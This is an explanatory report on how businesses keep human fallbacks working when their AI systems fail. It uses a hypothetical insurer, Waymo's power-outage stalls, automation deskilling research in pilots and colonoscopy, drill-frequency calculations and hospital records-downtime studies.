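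Each stalled car could make the queue harder to clear. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to move them in a particular order. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

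Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests when it was much smaller. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company had not adjusted them to the size of its fleet.

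| | UK air traffic control | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Conventional software | AI |
| What went wrong | The main system and its backup both stopped | The cars asked for help faster than staff could give it |
| Human capacity | About 60 flight plans an hour, against 700 to 800 normally | 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, as of March 2026 |
| Time before harm | About two hours | Almost none, since a waiting car blocks the road |
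| How the company reduced the load | Fewer flights | A pause in service |

Both companies had enough people for ordinary days, when the software needed help with only a few cases, but too few when a single cause affected a large part of the work at once. NATS had some time to limit flights before its data became unreliable, whereas Waymo's cars were already in traffic.

Waymo can now send its cars instructions during a regional power cut so that they do not have to request human help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check on the cars' decisions in unusual conditions. Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. KQED reports that a city supervisor has since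 asked the company about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026.

The insurer could run into Waymo's problem after a flood, even if its AI is working perfectly. Suppose the AI normally refers 2 per cent of claims, or 48 a day, to handlers because it is unsure of them. A flood might double the day's claims to 4,800 and make many of them unusual, so that the AI refers 15 per cent. The handlers would receive 720 claims that day but could decide only 480. The insurer should set a trigger for the number of referred claims as well as for the AI's failures, and decide in advance which referred claims can wait.

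## Why do unused fallbacks stop working?

The insurer's fallback depends on 12 handlers who can each decide 40 claims a day. The insurer may have had those handlers when it bought the AI. Three years later the same plan could fail because the staff, the software and the number of claims have changed.

### How a fallback decays

Handlers who used to decide claims get out of practice. They may take longer over each claim or forget checks they once made by habit, such as confirming that a builder's estimate covers the damaged room.

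Some handlers also leave. If a quarter leave each year and the insurer replaces them, only about five of the original 12 remain after three years. The replacements have only ever worked alongside the AI, and fewer colleagues remain who can teach them to decide a claim without it.

The number of claims may grow, and an insurer with a fast AI can handle the growth without hiring anyone. Its staff then fall further behind the workload they would face without the AI. If claims grow by 15 per cent a year and the insurer keeps 12 handlers, the number of claims each handler would face without the AI also grows by 15 per cent a year.

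| Years since the insurer bought the AI | Original handlers left | Urgent claims a day | Handlers needed at 40 claims a day | Handlers needed at 30 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 240 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 276 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 317 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 365 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 420 | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 483 | 13 | 17 |

The handlers can still cover the urgent claims after four years if they keep up their speed, but they fall short in the third year if they have slowed to 30 claims a day. A manager who looked at either change alone might see no reason to worry. As Waymo's fleet grew, its remote staff fell behind in much the same way.

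Forms and data links also go out of date. The insurer might start selling a new kind of policy that the paper form does not mention. The IT department might move the policy database to a new server, while the program that updates the emergency laptop keeps copying from the old one. Knight Capital's unused trading feature broke in a similar way, and nobody noticed for seven years.

Licences and passwords lapse. If the finance department cancels every software account that nobody has used for 90 days, it may remove the handlers' access to the payment screen, which they need only when the AI is off.

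Finally, people forget who is allowed to start the fallback. The deputy on the printed list may have changed jobs, and a new claims manager may assume that only the head of IT can stop the AI. The handlers then wait for permission, even though someone in the room could have given it.

A fallback works only if all its parts work. Suppose it needs seven: skilled handlers, enough of them, current forms, working data links, paid licences, valid passwords and a manager who knows she is allowed to invoke the plan. If each has a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year without attention, and they fail independently, the chance that all seven last the year is 0.95⁷, or about 70 per cent. After two years it is about 49 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is invented, but it shows why a manager who checks one part and finds it in order still knows little about whether the whole fallback works.

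### Why nobody notices

While the AI works, none of these faults has any consequences, so nobody repairs them. When a process runs every day, people complain about its mistakes, and the complaints lead to repairs. But customers do not complain about an outdated paper form they never see, and a handler does not find out that her password has expired if she never uses it.

Neglecting a fallback saves money immediately. Cancelling 12 unused licences reduces this month's bill, and the person who cancels them may not know what they were for. A different department deals with the consequences later, during an outage.

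The AI can also hide a fault in the fallback. The insurer's conventional software identifies urgent claims using a question on the claim form that asks whether the customer has somewhere safe to sleep. If someone redesigned the website and dropped the question, the AI might still recognise urgent claims from what customers wrote about their homes. Nobody would notice the question was gone until the AI failed and all 2,400 claims arrived in one unsorted queue.

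Short outages reveal some of these problems. If the handlers take over for half an hour every month, they will soon notice an expired password or a missing question. But they will not find out whether they can keep going for two weeks, or whether anyone remembers how to hire temporary staff.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic explanation of why automation makes its human backup worse. It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, where automatic systems had taken over the controls and human operators watched them.

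Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who regards people as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

Operators need practice to keep the skills required to take over a process. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are out of practice and have more to do.

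People also recall best the knowledge they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reports a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A fallback may therefore work well for some years after a company automates, then fail once its former manual operators have retired, even if nothing else has changed.

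An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system without warning lacks that knowledge and must act on very little information.

Watching an automated system is not a substitute for operating it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

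She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Few businesses would think of this, because training seems less necessary for a system that almost never fails.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's experiments and did not measure how much skill operators had lost. Some of her argument applies poorly to an office, where a clumsy handler does not make a claim overshoot and can usually take ten minutes to read a file before acting. The insurer's handlers are also better off than Bainbridge's operators because they review 80 claims a day between them, or six or seven each. However, they see the AI's decision, so a handler who glances at it and agrees gets no practice in deciding.

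### How fast skills fade

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, give a rough idea of how quickly people lose skills they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had stopped using a skill they had learned. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary. There was almost no loss immediately after training, but after more than a year without use it reached 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an average person would by then perform better than only about 8 per cent of people did at the end of training.

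Arthur and colleagues also found that mental tasks suffered more than physical ones, and that tasks demanding accuracy suffered more than tasks demanding speed. Deciding an insurance claim is a mental task that demands accuracy, so it is in the more affected group in both comparisons.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months and half the speed after about 13 months. Someone returning to an old task might therefore work at nearly her former pace while making many more mistakes, which a manager who counted only decisions per hour would miss.

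The second meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, so its figures do not apply directly to reading insurance policies. Both meta-analyses measure skill retention from the end of training. A handler who decided claims for ten years before the business adopted AI may well retain more skill than someone who took a course and then stopped, which is a good reason to study experienced professionals separately.

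### Airline pilots without their flight computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. A second pilot sat beside each of them and carried out orders, but did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

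The 16 pilots could still fly by hand, although only two said they even sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. Approaching the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying manually and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse in one busy phase, the climb after an abandoned landing. There they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when the autopilot was off but the computer still showed them how to steer, and only 2 when that guidance was off too.

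The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer. They had all had plenty of training in the method, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, so they remembered how to work the controls, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six then flew in the wrong direction. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

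They also struggled with faulty instruments after the researchers switched off the automatic warnings. All 16 noticed that the altimeter was wrong, but 12 of them followed it away from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall alarm went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

Casner told Inside Science that hand skills are like tying shoes or riding a bike, and people who have learned them well tend to keep them, whereas thinking skills require a person to stop and consider the situation. This partly corrects Bainbridge, who expected physical skill to deteriorate too. For the insurer, it suggests that handlers will remember how to open a file and issue a payment, but may not notice that a document is missing or know what to do about it. A drill that only checked whether they could log in and fill in the form would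 test the skills they are likely to keep anyway.

Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for a new one.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues think these pilots may have stopped following the flight closely whenever the computer was navigating. It is also possible that weaker pilots daydream more. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were poor but not how much of the weakness automation caused.

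### Colonoscopy: a drop in Poland

Several studies of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, have measured how well doctors who are used to working with AI perform without it. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor looks. One measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

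In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The AI was then switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all the examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

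The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the rate was still lower after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, so any decline in their skill was in finding less serious growths.

Critics of the study have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including the assisted ones. He said the doctors may therefore have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute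 the extra examinations mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they accept that this could have affected the result. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could happen by chance if those starting rates had been unusually high.

Another figure from the study partly supports the critics. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they had AI. That difference could be chance, but it would make sense if something else about those three months, such as workload or the mix of patients, had lowered detection in every examination.

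In a later exchange of letters in the same journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had the AI, while they had it, and after it was removed altogether. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth, not only an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

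| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but afterwards they did no better than at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. These less experienced doctors are the closest match in the colonoscopy studies to Bainbridge's later generations, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before using the AI. None of the studies followed people who had learned the work with AI from the beginning.

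The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss. Given its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate after the AI could have been as low as about 23 per cent, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, so their results are weak evidence.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right because, when tested, the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If working with AI makes people look less carefully, the effect might wear off once they know the AI has been permanently removed. A business would then see the worst performance in the first hours of an outage and better work in the second week after withdrawing the AI.

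*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on that explanation. A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also switched between working with and without AI, but their detection rate without it did not decline. However, the study covered only one hospital, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

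The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on lost skill inconsistent, which is fair. That evidence also comes from a milder situation than the insurer's. All of these doctors still held the camera and examined the bowel themselves, and those in Poland and Japan did about half of their examinations without AI. The insurer's AI decides whole claims, and most of them never reach a handler. Even if doctors keep their skill while working without AI half the time, people who hardly do the work at all may still lose theirs. The pilots are a closer comparison because the computer had taken over navigation and they did not practise it.

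### When a skill is worth losing

Not every lost skill is a problem. In a letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who leaves spotting polyps to the AI might more carefully inspect the folds of the bowel that the camera can easily miss. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift with the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or misleading.

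Rough arithmetic suggests that an AI that failed one day in a hundred would easily be worth the lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a hospital gained 8.1 points whenever the AI was on and lost 6.0 to reduced skill whenever it was off, it would find more adenomas as long as the AI was on more than 43 per cent of the time.

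However, the gain may be smaller than 8.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues note that doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have been using AI on other patients. If that made them less careful without it, the trials would overstate the AI's benefit. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals largely avoids this problem because it compared 42 hospitals that had the AI with 97 others. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the AI significantly raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. No randomised trial has yet shown that finding these extra growths reduces cancer.

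An average like this is reasonable for colonoscopy, because a missed polyp does the same harm whether or not it happens during an outage. It would mislead the insurer. If the insurer's handlers could no longer decide claims, one lost day would leave all 240 urgent customers without help at once, and those customers would still have nowhere to sleep even if decisions were slightly better on the other 99 days.

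A business can therefore let a skill lapse if the work can wait until the AI returns, or if it can stop safely. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and then nobody needs the skill to run the process by hand. A business can also let a skill lapse if conventional software does the job. The insurer's handlers may once have worked out the value of a ten-year-old sofa from printed tables, but they have no reason to keep practising if a small program does the calculation and still runs when the AI is off.

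A skill may be worth keeping even if nobody needs it during an outage, because people also use it to judge the AI. A handler who can no longer decide a claim herself cannot tell whether the AI decided it correctly, so her manual override becomes unreliable along with the fallback. If complicated disputes over business losses can wait until an outage ends, for example, the insurer could let its handlers forget how to settle them, but it would then need someone else, such as an outside specialist, to check the AI's decisions on them.

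In all these cases, the insurer should decide to give up the skill and change its plans to match. If the continuity plan still says that handlers will take over the disputes, the manager will count on them in an outage and only then find out that none of them can do it.

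## How can a fallback be kept ready?

A fault in a fallback, such as an expired password or a missing question on a form, does no harm until the AI fails, so a business has to look for such faults. The most reliable way to find them is to use the fallback while the AI is still working. How often to do this depends on how quickly faults appear and how much each test costs.

### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults appear in the insurer's fallback at a constant average rate, *r*, and any one of them is enough to break it. Suppose also that every test finds all the faults and the insurer repairs them at once. The chance that the fallback has broken by time *t* after a test is then 1 − e^(−rt). It starts at zero, rises until the next test and drops back to zero. Since the AI could fail at any moment, the useful figure is the average over the interval between tests, *T*:

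Average chance that the fallback is broken = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

When rT is small, this is about rT ÷ 2, because a fault that appears between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. Engineers use the same formula for equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as a valve that stops a storage tank from overfilling. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand call the result the average probability of failure on demand.

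If the insurer's fallback develops one fault every two years on average, *r* is 0.5 a year.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the fallback is broken | Chance just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 4% |
| 3 months | 6% | 12% |
| 6 months | 12% | 22% |
| 1 year | 21% | 39% |
| 2 years | 37% | 63% |

If nobody tests the fallback at all, the chance that it is broken reaches 92 per cent after five years.

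At this rate, only 12 per cent of quarterly tests would find a fault, and the insurer would have a 37 per cent chance of passing eight in a row. Passing every test for two years is therefore weak evidence that it can stop testing.

Testing more often is safer but costs more. Suppose a drill takes all 12 handlers half a day, which costs $1,200 at $200 a day each. Suppose the insurer loses its AI for a full day once every two years, and that a working fallback would prevent the $48,000 of harm to urgent customers. A perfectly reliable fallback would be worth $24,000 a year, and the insurer loses part of that whenever the fallback turns out to be broken.

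| Drills a year | Cost of the drills | Expected harm from a broken fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $5,100 | $6,300 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $2,800 | $5,200 |
| 4 | $4,800 | $1,400 | $6,200 |
| 12 | $14,400 | $500 | $14,900 |

Two drills a year are the cheapest choice here. A business can estimate its own best interval as √(2c ÷ rH), where *c* is the cost of a test and *H* is the yearly harm that a perfectly reliable fallback would prevent. For the insurer, this gives 0.45 years, or a little over five months. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar calculation for standby equipment that cannot respond to an emergency during a test or repair, so testing it too often reduces its availability.

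### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that each test leaves the fallback as good as new, but most tests cover only part of it. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, illustrates this with invented failure rates for a safety valve. If engineers test the whole valve every four years, its average chance of failing when needed is 3.2 per cent. If they also test some of its functions every three months, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. Testing those functions every hour would barely lower it further, because the functions tested only every four years account for 1.4 percentage points of that.

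Suppose the insurer's quarterly drill can find 80 per cent of the faults in its fallback. The others involve things that a half-day drill doesn't test, such as hiring temporary handlers for a long outage. After five years of these drills, the chance that some part of the fallback is broken would be about 42 per cent, and daily drills would cut it only to 39 per cent. A yearly exercise that covered the remaining faults would reduce the average chance to about 9 per cent.

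Slow repairs also weaken the protection. Lundteigen and Rausand estimate the extra risk as the fault rate multiplied by the average repair time. If the insurer takes two months to fix each fault, this adds about 8 percentage points to the 6 per cent risk that remains with quarterly tests. A manager who cannot get the IT department to act on the last drill's findings would gain more from faster repairs than from another drill.

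Faults in an office also tend to appear together, when someone redesigns the website, moves a database or reorganises a department, rather than at a constant rate. The insurer should therefore test after each of these changes as well as on fixed dates. The formula does not fit skill because skill fades gradually. The insurer may find in a drill that a handler has slowed from 40 claims a day to 30, but one afternoon's practice will not restore her speed.

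The most serious problem is an event that disables the AI and the fallback together. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system with three sensors, at least two of which must work. If 10 per cent of faults affect all three sensors at once, these shared faults account for about 87 per cent of the system's chance of failing. If one in five losses of the insurer's AI also disabled the fallback, perhaps because a cyberattack had shut down every computer, the chance that the fallback would be broken when the AI failed would rise from 6 to about 25 per cent. More frequent tests would barely reduce that chance. The insurer would need to make the fallback more independent, for example by printing the list of policies.

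The formula suits rare, long outages better than frequent, short ones. HSE advises that real emergencies should be much rarer than tests, so that each fault shows up in a test first. An insurer that runs quarterly drills but whose AI fails for half an hour every month has more emergencies than drills. It can treat each outage as a test if the handlers take over and someone writes down what went wrong.

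### Four ways to practise

The insurer can test its fallback in four ways, which find different faults. In a *tabletop discussion*, staff talk through the runbook without carrying it out. In a *drill*, they switch off the AI and decide claims themselves. In a *planned rotation*, the insurer regularly runs part of the process on the fallback for a whole day. For example, six handlers could decide all the urgent claims on one day a month while the AI decided the rest, and the other six could do the same the next month. With a *fixed manual share*, handlers always decide a fixed share of live claims without AI.

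| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Missing steps, old phone numbers, confusion over who decides | Expired passwords, lost skill | $300 for two hours with six people |
| Drill with the AI off | Broken data links, lack of access, a slow switch | Problems that appear only after several hours or days | $1,200 for half a day |
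| Planned rotation | Tiredness, mistakes in real payments, slow reconciliation | What happens without warning | $14,400 a year for one day a month |
| Fixed manual share | Falling speed or accuracy, from day to day | Whether the insurer can switch all the urgent claims at once | $150,000 a year for 5 per cent of claims |

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance for businesses that use AI agents, recommends tabletop exercises every quarter and full drills twice a year. AWS does not explain how it chose these frequencies or report results from businesses that followed them, so the match with the insurer's cheapest interval is a coincidence. AWS expects the tabletop exercises to catch outdated references and missing steps, and the drills to catch "everything tabletop exercises miss".

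That is too much to expect, because AWS also advises holding the drills in a non-production environment, a copy of the system that serves no real customers. Using a copy protects customers from mistakes, but a handler's password may work on the copy and fail on the real payment screen. The insurer could do most of the drill on the copy, then have each handler issue one small real payment by hand.

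AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out. The insurer can test for this by leaving its most experienced handler out of a drill. If the others cannot finish without calling her, they need training, and the runbook probably needs more detail.

A planned shutdown lets staff practise using the fallback on real work while limiting the risk. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how one hospital shut down its main system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. to upgrade it. The hospital, which had 1,936 inpatients at the time, notified departments in advance and switched to an emergency prescription program. Staff issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to carry out. This gave the hospital a measured time for its fallback, but only for a quiet period that staff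 had prepared for. The same program might be much slower on a weekday morning.

### The price of a permanent manual share

Five per cent of the insurer's claims is 120 a day. If each handler can decide 40 a day, this work would occupy three handlers full time, a quarter of the staff, and cost $150,000 a year. If the same three people always did it, the other nine would get no practice, so the insurer should rotate it. Each handler would then spend one day in four deciding claims without AI.

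The expense is hard to justify as a test alone, because it is more than six times the $24,000 a year that a perfectly reliable fallback would be worth under the assumptions above. An insurer that expected long withdrawals might still pay it, because skilled handlers could also train temporary staff.

However, the manual share could replace the sample of 50 AI decisions that handlers already spend ten hours a day checking. If the AI also decided the 120 manual claims in the background, with its answers hidden, the insurer could compare the two sets of decisions instead. It would have more than twice as many comparisons, and the extra work would fall from 24 hours a day to 14, or about $87,500 a year.

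An even cheaper option is to keep the sample of 50 and hide the AI's decision until the handler has made her own. The insurer already allows the full 12 minutes for each of these claims, so each handler would get about four practice claims a day for almost no extra money. The insurer would still need drills to practise switching systems and issuing payments, but handlers would keep using the kind of judgement that pilots in the simulator study had lost. The 30 urgent refusals are less suitable because a handler who knows she reviews only refusals also knows what the AI decided.

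No evidence shows that 5 per cent, or four claims a day, is enough to maintain a handler's skill. The insurer would have to choose a share of claims and watch the error rate.

### How airlines handle the same problem

Airlines have dealt with this problem for much longer. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for airlines in the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes of total flight time. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advice from the American aviation regulator, recommends that airlines let pilots practise on ordinary flights as well as in training. It encourages them to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially a whole flight, if the captain judges that the weather, traffic and workload allow it.

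The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This counts against a rigid 5 per cent share at the insurer, particularly on the day after a flood. But airline pilots take off and land by hand anyway, whereas the insurer's handlers might never find a convenient day to practise if the choice were left to them. A minimum share that the manager can suspend in busy periods would be a reasonable compromise.

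Europe's regulator is more cautious. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but calls for careful assessment of the conditions. It also asks airlines to monitor flight data and adjust their policies if pilots who fly by hand stray further from normal flight paths. Both regulators' advice is voluntary, and neither gives figures on how much pilots improved at airlines that followed it.

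Monitoring meant to make manual practice safe can discourage people from practising. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade magazine's report on a survey of just over 20 airlines, respondents said that pilots avoided manual flying for fear that flight data would show their mistakes. Less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. The survey is too small to establish how common such avoidance is, but the insurer could easily create the same fear by using drill results in pay reviews. To help newer handlers get enough practice, it could give them the first turn at manual work instead of asking for volunteers.

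The FAA also warns that pilots may do well in familiar, repeated exercises without having much underlying skill. If an insurer rehearses the same outage every six months, its handlers will get good at handling that outage but not necessarily others. The insurer should vary the exercise by removing a repair bill from a file, adding claims that the AI left half finished, or telling the engineer that the manager on duty cannot be reached.

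### What happened when hospitals lost their records

Hospitals provide the most useful evidence from real failures, because many rely on electronic records and have paper procedures for when those records are unavailable. The Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime* summarises American guidance from 2025, which recommends reviewing recovery plans every year and keeping paper forms ready.

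Staff may not follow a fallback procedure even when one exists. A database of 80,381 safety reports contained 76 that explicitly described an incident during a loss of electronic records, almost half of them concerning laboratory orders and results. In 35 of the 76, the organisation had no procedure for the loss or staff did not follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 21. These numbers probably make procedures look less effective than they are, because staff have less reason to file a safety report when everything goes well.

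Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, studied a 300-bed American hospital that lost all its computer systems to a ransomware attack in 2016. The systems were off for about 48 hours and came back gradually over the next 48. The hospital had disaster plans on file and complied with the relevant regulations. Its laboratory had held some drills for losing its computers, but its emergency department had held no comprehensive drill.

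Laboratory tests took an average of 20 minutes longer than normal, an increase of 62 per cent. Staff told the researchers that the real delays often lasted hours. The researchers could not check this against the paper records because staff seldom wrote down when they reported a result to a doctor, although the procedure required it. The insurer's form already has a field for the time of each decision, and a drill would show whether handlers fill it in when they are busy.

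The interviews, with 17 employees at this hospital and another in the same network, also revealed problems that a drill might have found:

- Nurses had received no formal training for the loss of the records and relied on senior colleagues who remembered working on paper. Those colleagues became overloaded.
- Some staff knew only half of a procedure and improvised the rest, which caused confusion when the next shift took over.
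- Doctors kept ordering the full range of tests, although the laboratory now had to do every step by hand.

More practice could not have solved the last problem completely, because the laboratory had no way to provide enough staff to handle the whole workload by hand. It could process about 6,000 tests an hour, and only 15 per cent of them normally needed human help. A joint drill might still have taught doctors to order fewer tests. The insurer has the same reason to include its call centre in a drill, so that its staff do not promise customers a decision by the evening.

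Staff can also cope without following the plan. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 16 staff at an English hospital that lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital had formal guidance, but staff relied mainly on informal workarounds. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed about how close it had come to a serious incident. A manager who saw only the harm record might have wrongly credited the written plan.

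A drill can rest on the same mistaken assumptions as the plan. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes a virtual hospital that Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea built so that staff could practise treating seven simulated patients during an outage. The exercise assumes that the main system has failed but that the network and internal messaging still work. It would prepare staff well for a failed software update but poorly for an attack like the one Larsen and colleagues studied.

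### Do drills improve the result?

There is good reason to believe that drills reveal faults. If a handler cannot log in during a drill, no controlled trial is needed to show that she could not have logged in during an outage. The evidence that drills improve people's performance in the next real failure is much weaker.

The hospital studies cannot establish that preparation helps. Larsen and colleagues recommend drills for all staff, but they cannot show that the laboratory's earlier drills helped by comparing it with the emergency department, because the two do different work. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* found that staff had much more work during a breakdown, while the effect on crowding varied. It suggests that preparedness is probably important, but it did not compare prepared and unprepared departments in a way that could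 prove this.

There is a little more evidence on hospital drills for accidents with many casualties. These drills do seem to train staff, although the studies have weak designs. Simulations make participants more familiar with the plan and more confident, but confident people can still perform poorly, as the coders who missed hidden defects did. It is unclear whether tabletop exercises train anyone, so the insurer should use them to correct its runbook and not count them as practice for its handlers.

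A large business could produce better evidence itself by giving extra drills to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then comparing the speed and accuracy of the two halves in the next real outage. The insurer has too few handlers for a convincing trial, but a bank with hundreds of staff could run one at little cost.

### What to measure

The insurer can judge its fallback by what happens when people use it. The limits below are examples, and another business would need its own.

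| Measure | How to get it | When the insurer should act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch | Minutes from the AI's last decision to a handler's first urgent decision | Over 30 minutes |
| Volume sustained | Claims that each handler decides in a full day without AI | Below 30 |
| Error rate | A second handler decides 50 of the claims again without seeing the earlier decisions | Five or more wrong |
| Last real use | The date when each handler, password and form last served a real claim | Over 60 days ago |
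| Oldest open fault | Days since a drill or outage revealed it | Over 14 days |

At 30 claims a day each, the handlers can still cover the urgent claims with four people away. The insurer should measure their speed over a full day at least once a year. A handler who decides five claims in the first hour may decide only three in the eighth, and a half-day drill would not show the slowdown.

The time to switch depends heavily on the conditions. Staff will switch faster in a drill they expect on a Tuesday morning than in a failure at 2 a.m., so the insurer should record whether they had warning and who was on duty. It should also hold an occasional drill at night, when few claims would be affected.

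As with the daily sample of the AI's work, 50 decisions are too few to reveal a slight decline. Combining the samples from four drills would give a better estimate, as long as the handlers and the kinds of claim were similar.

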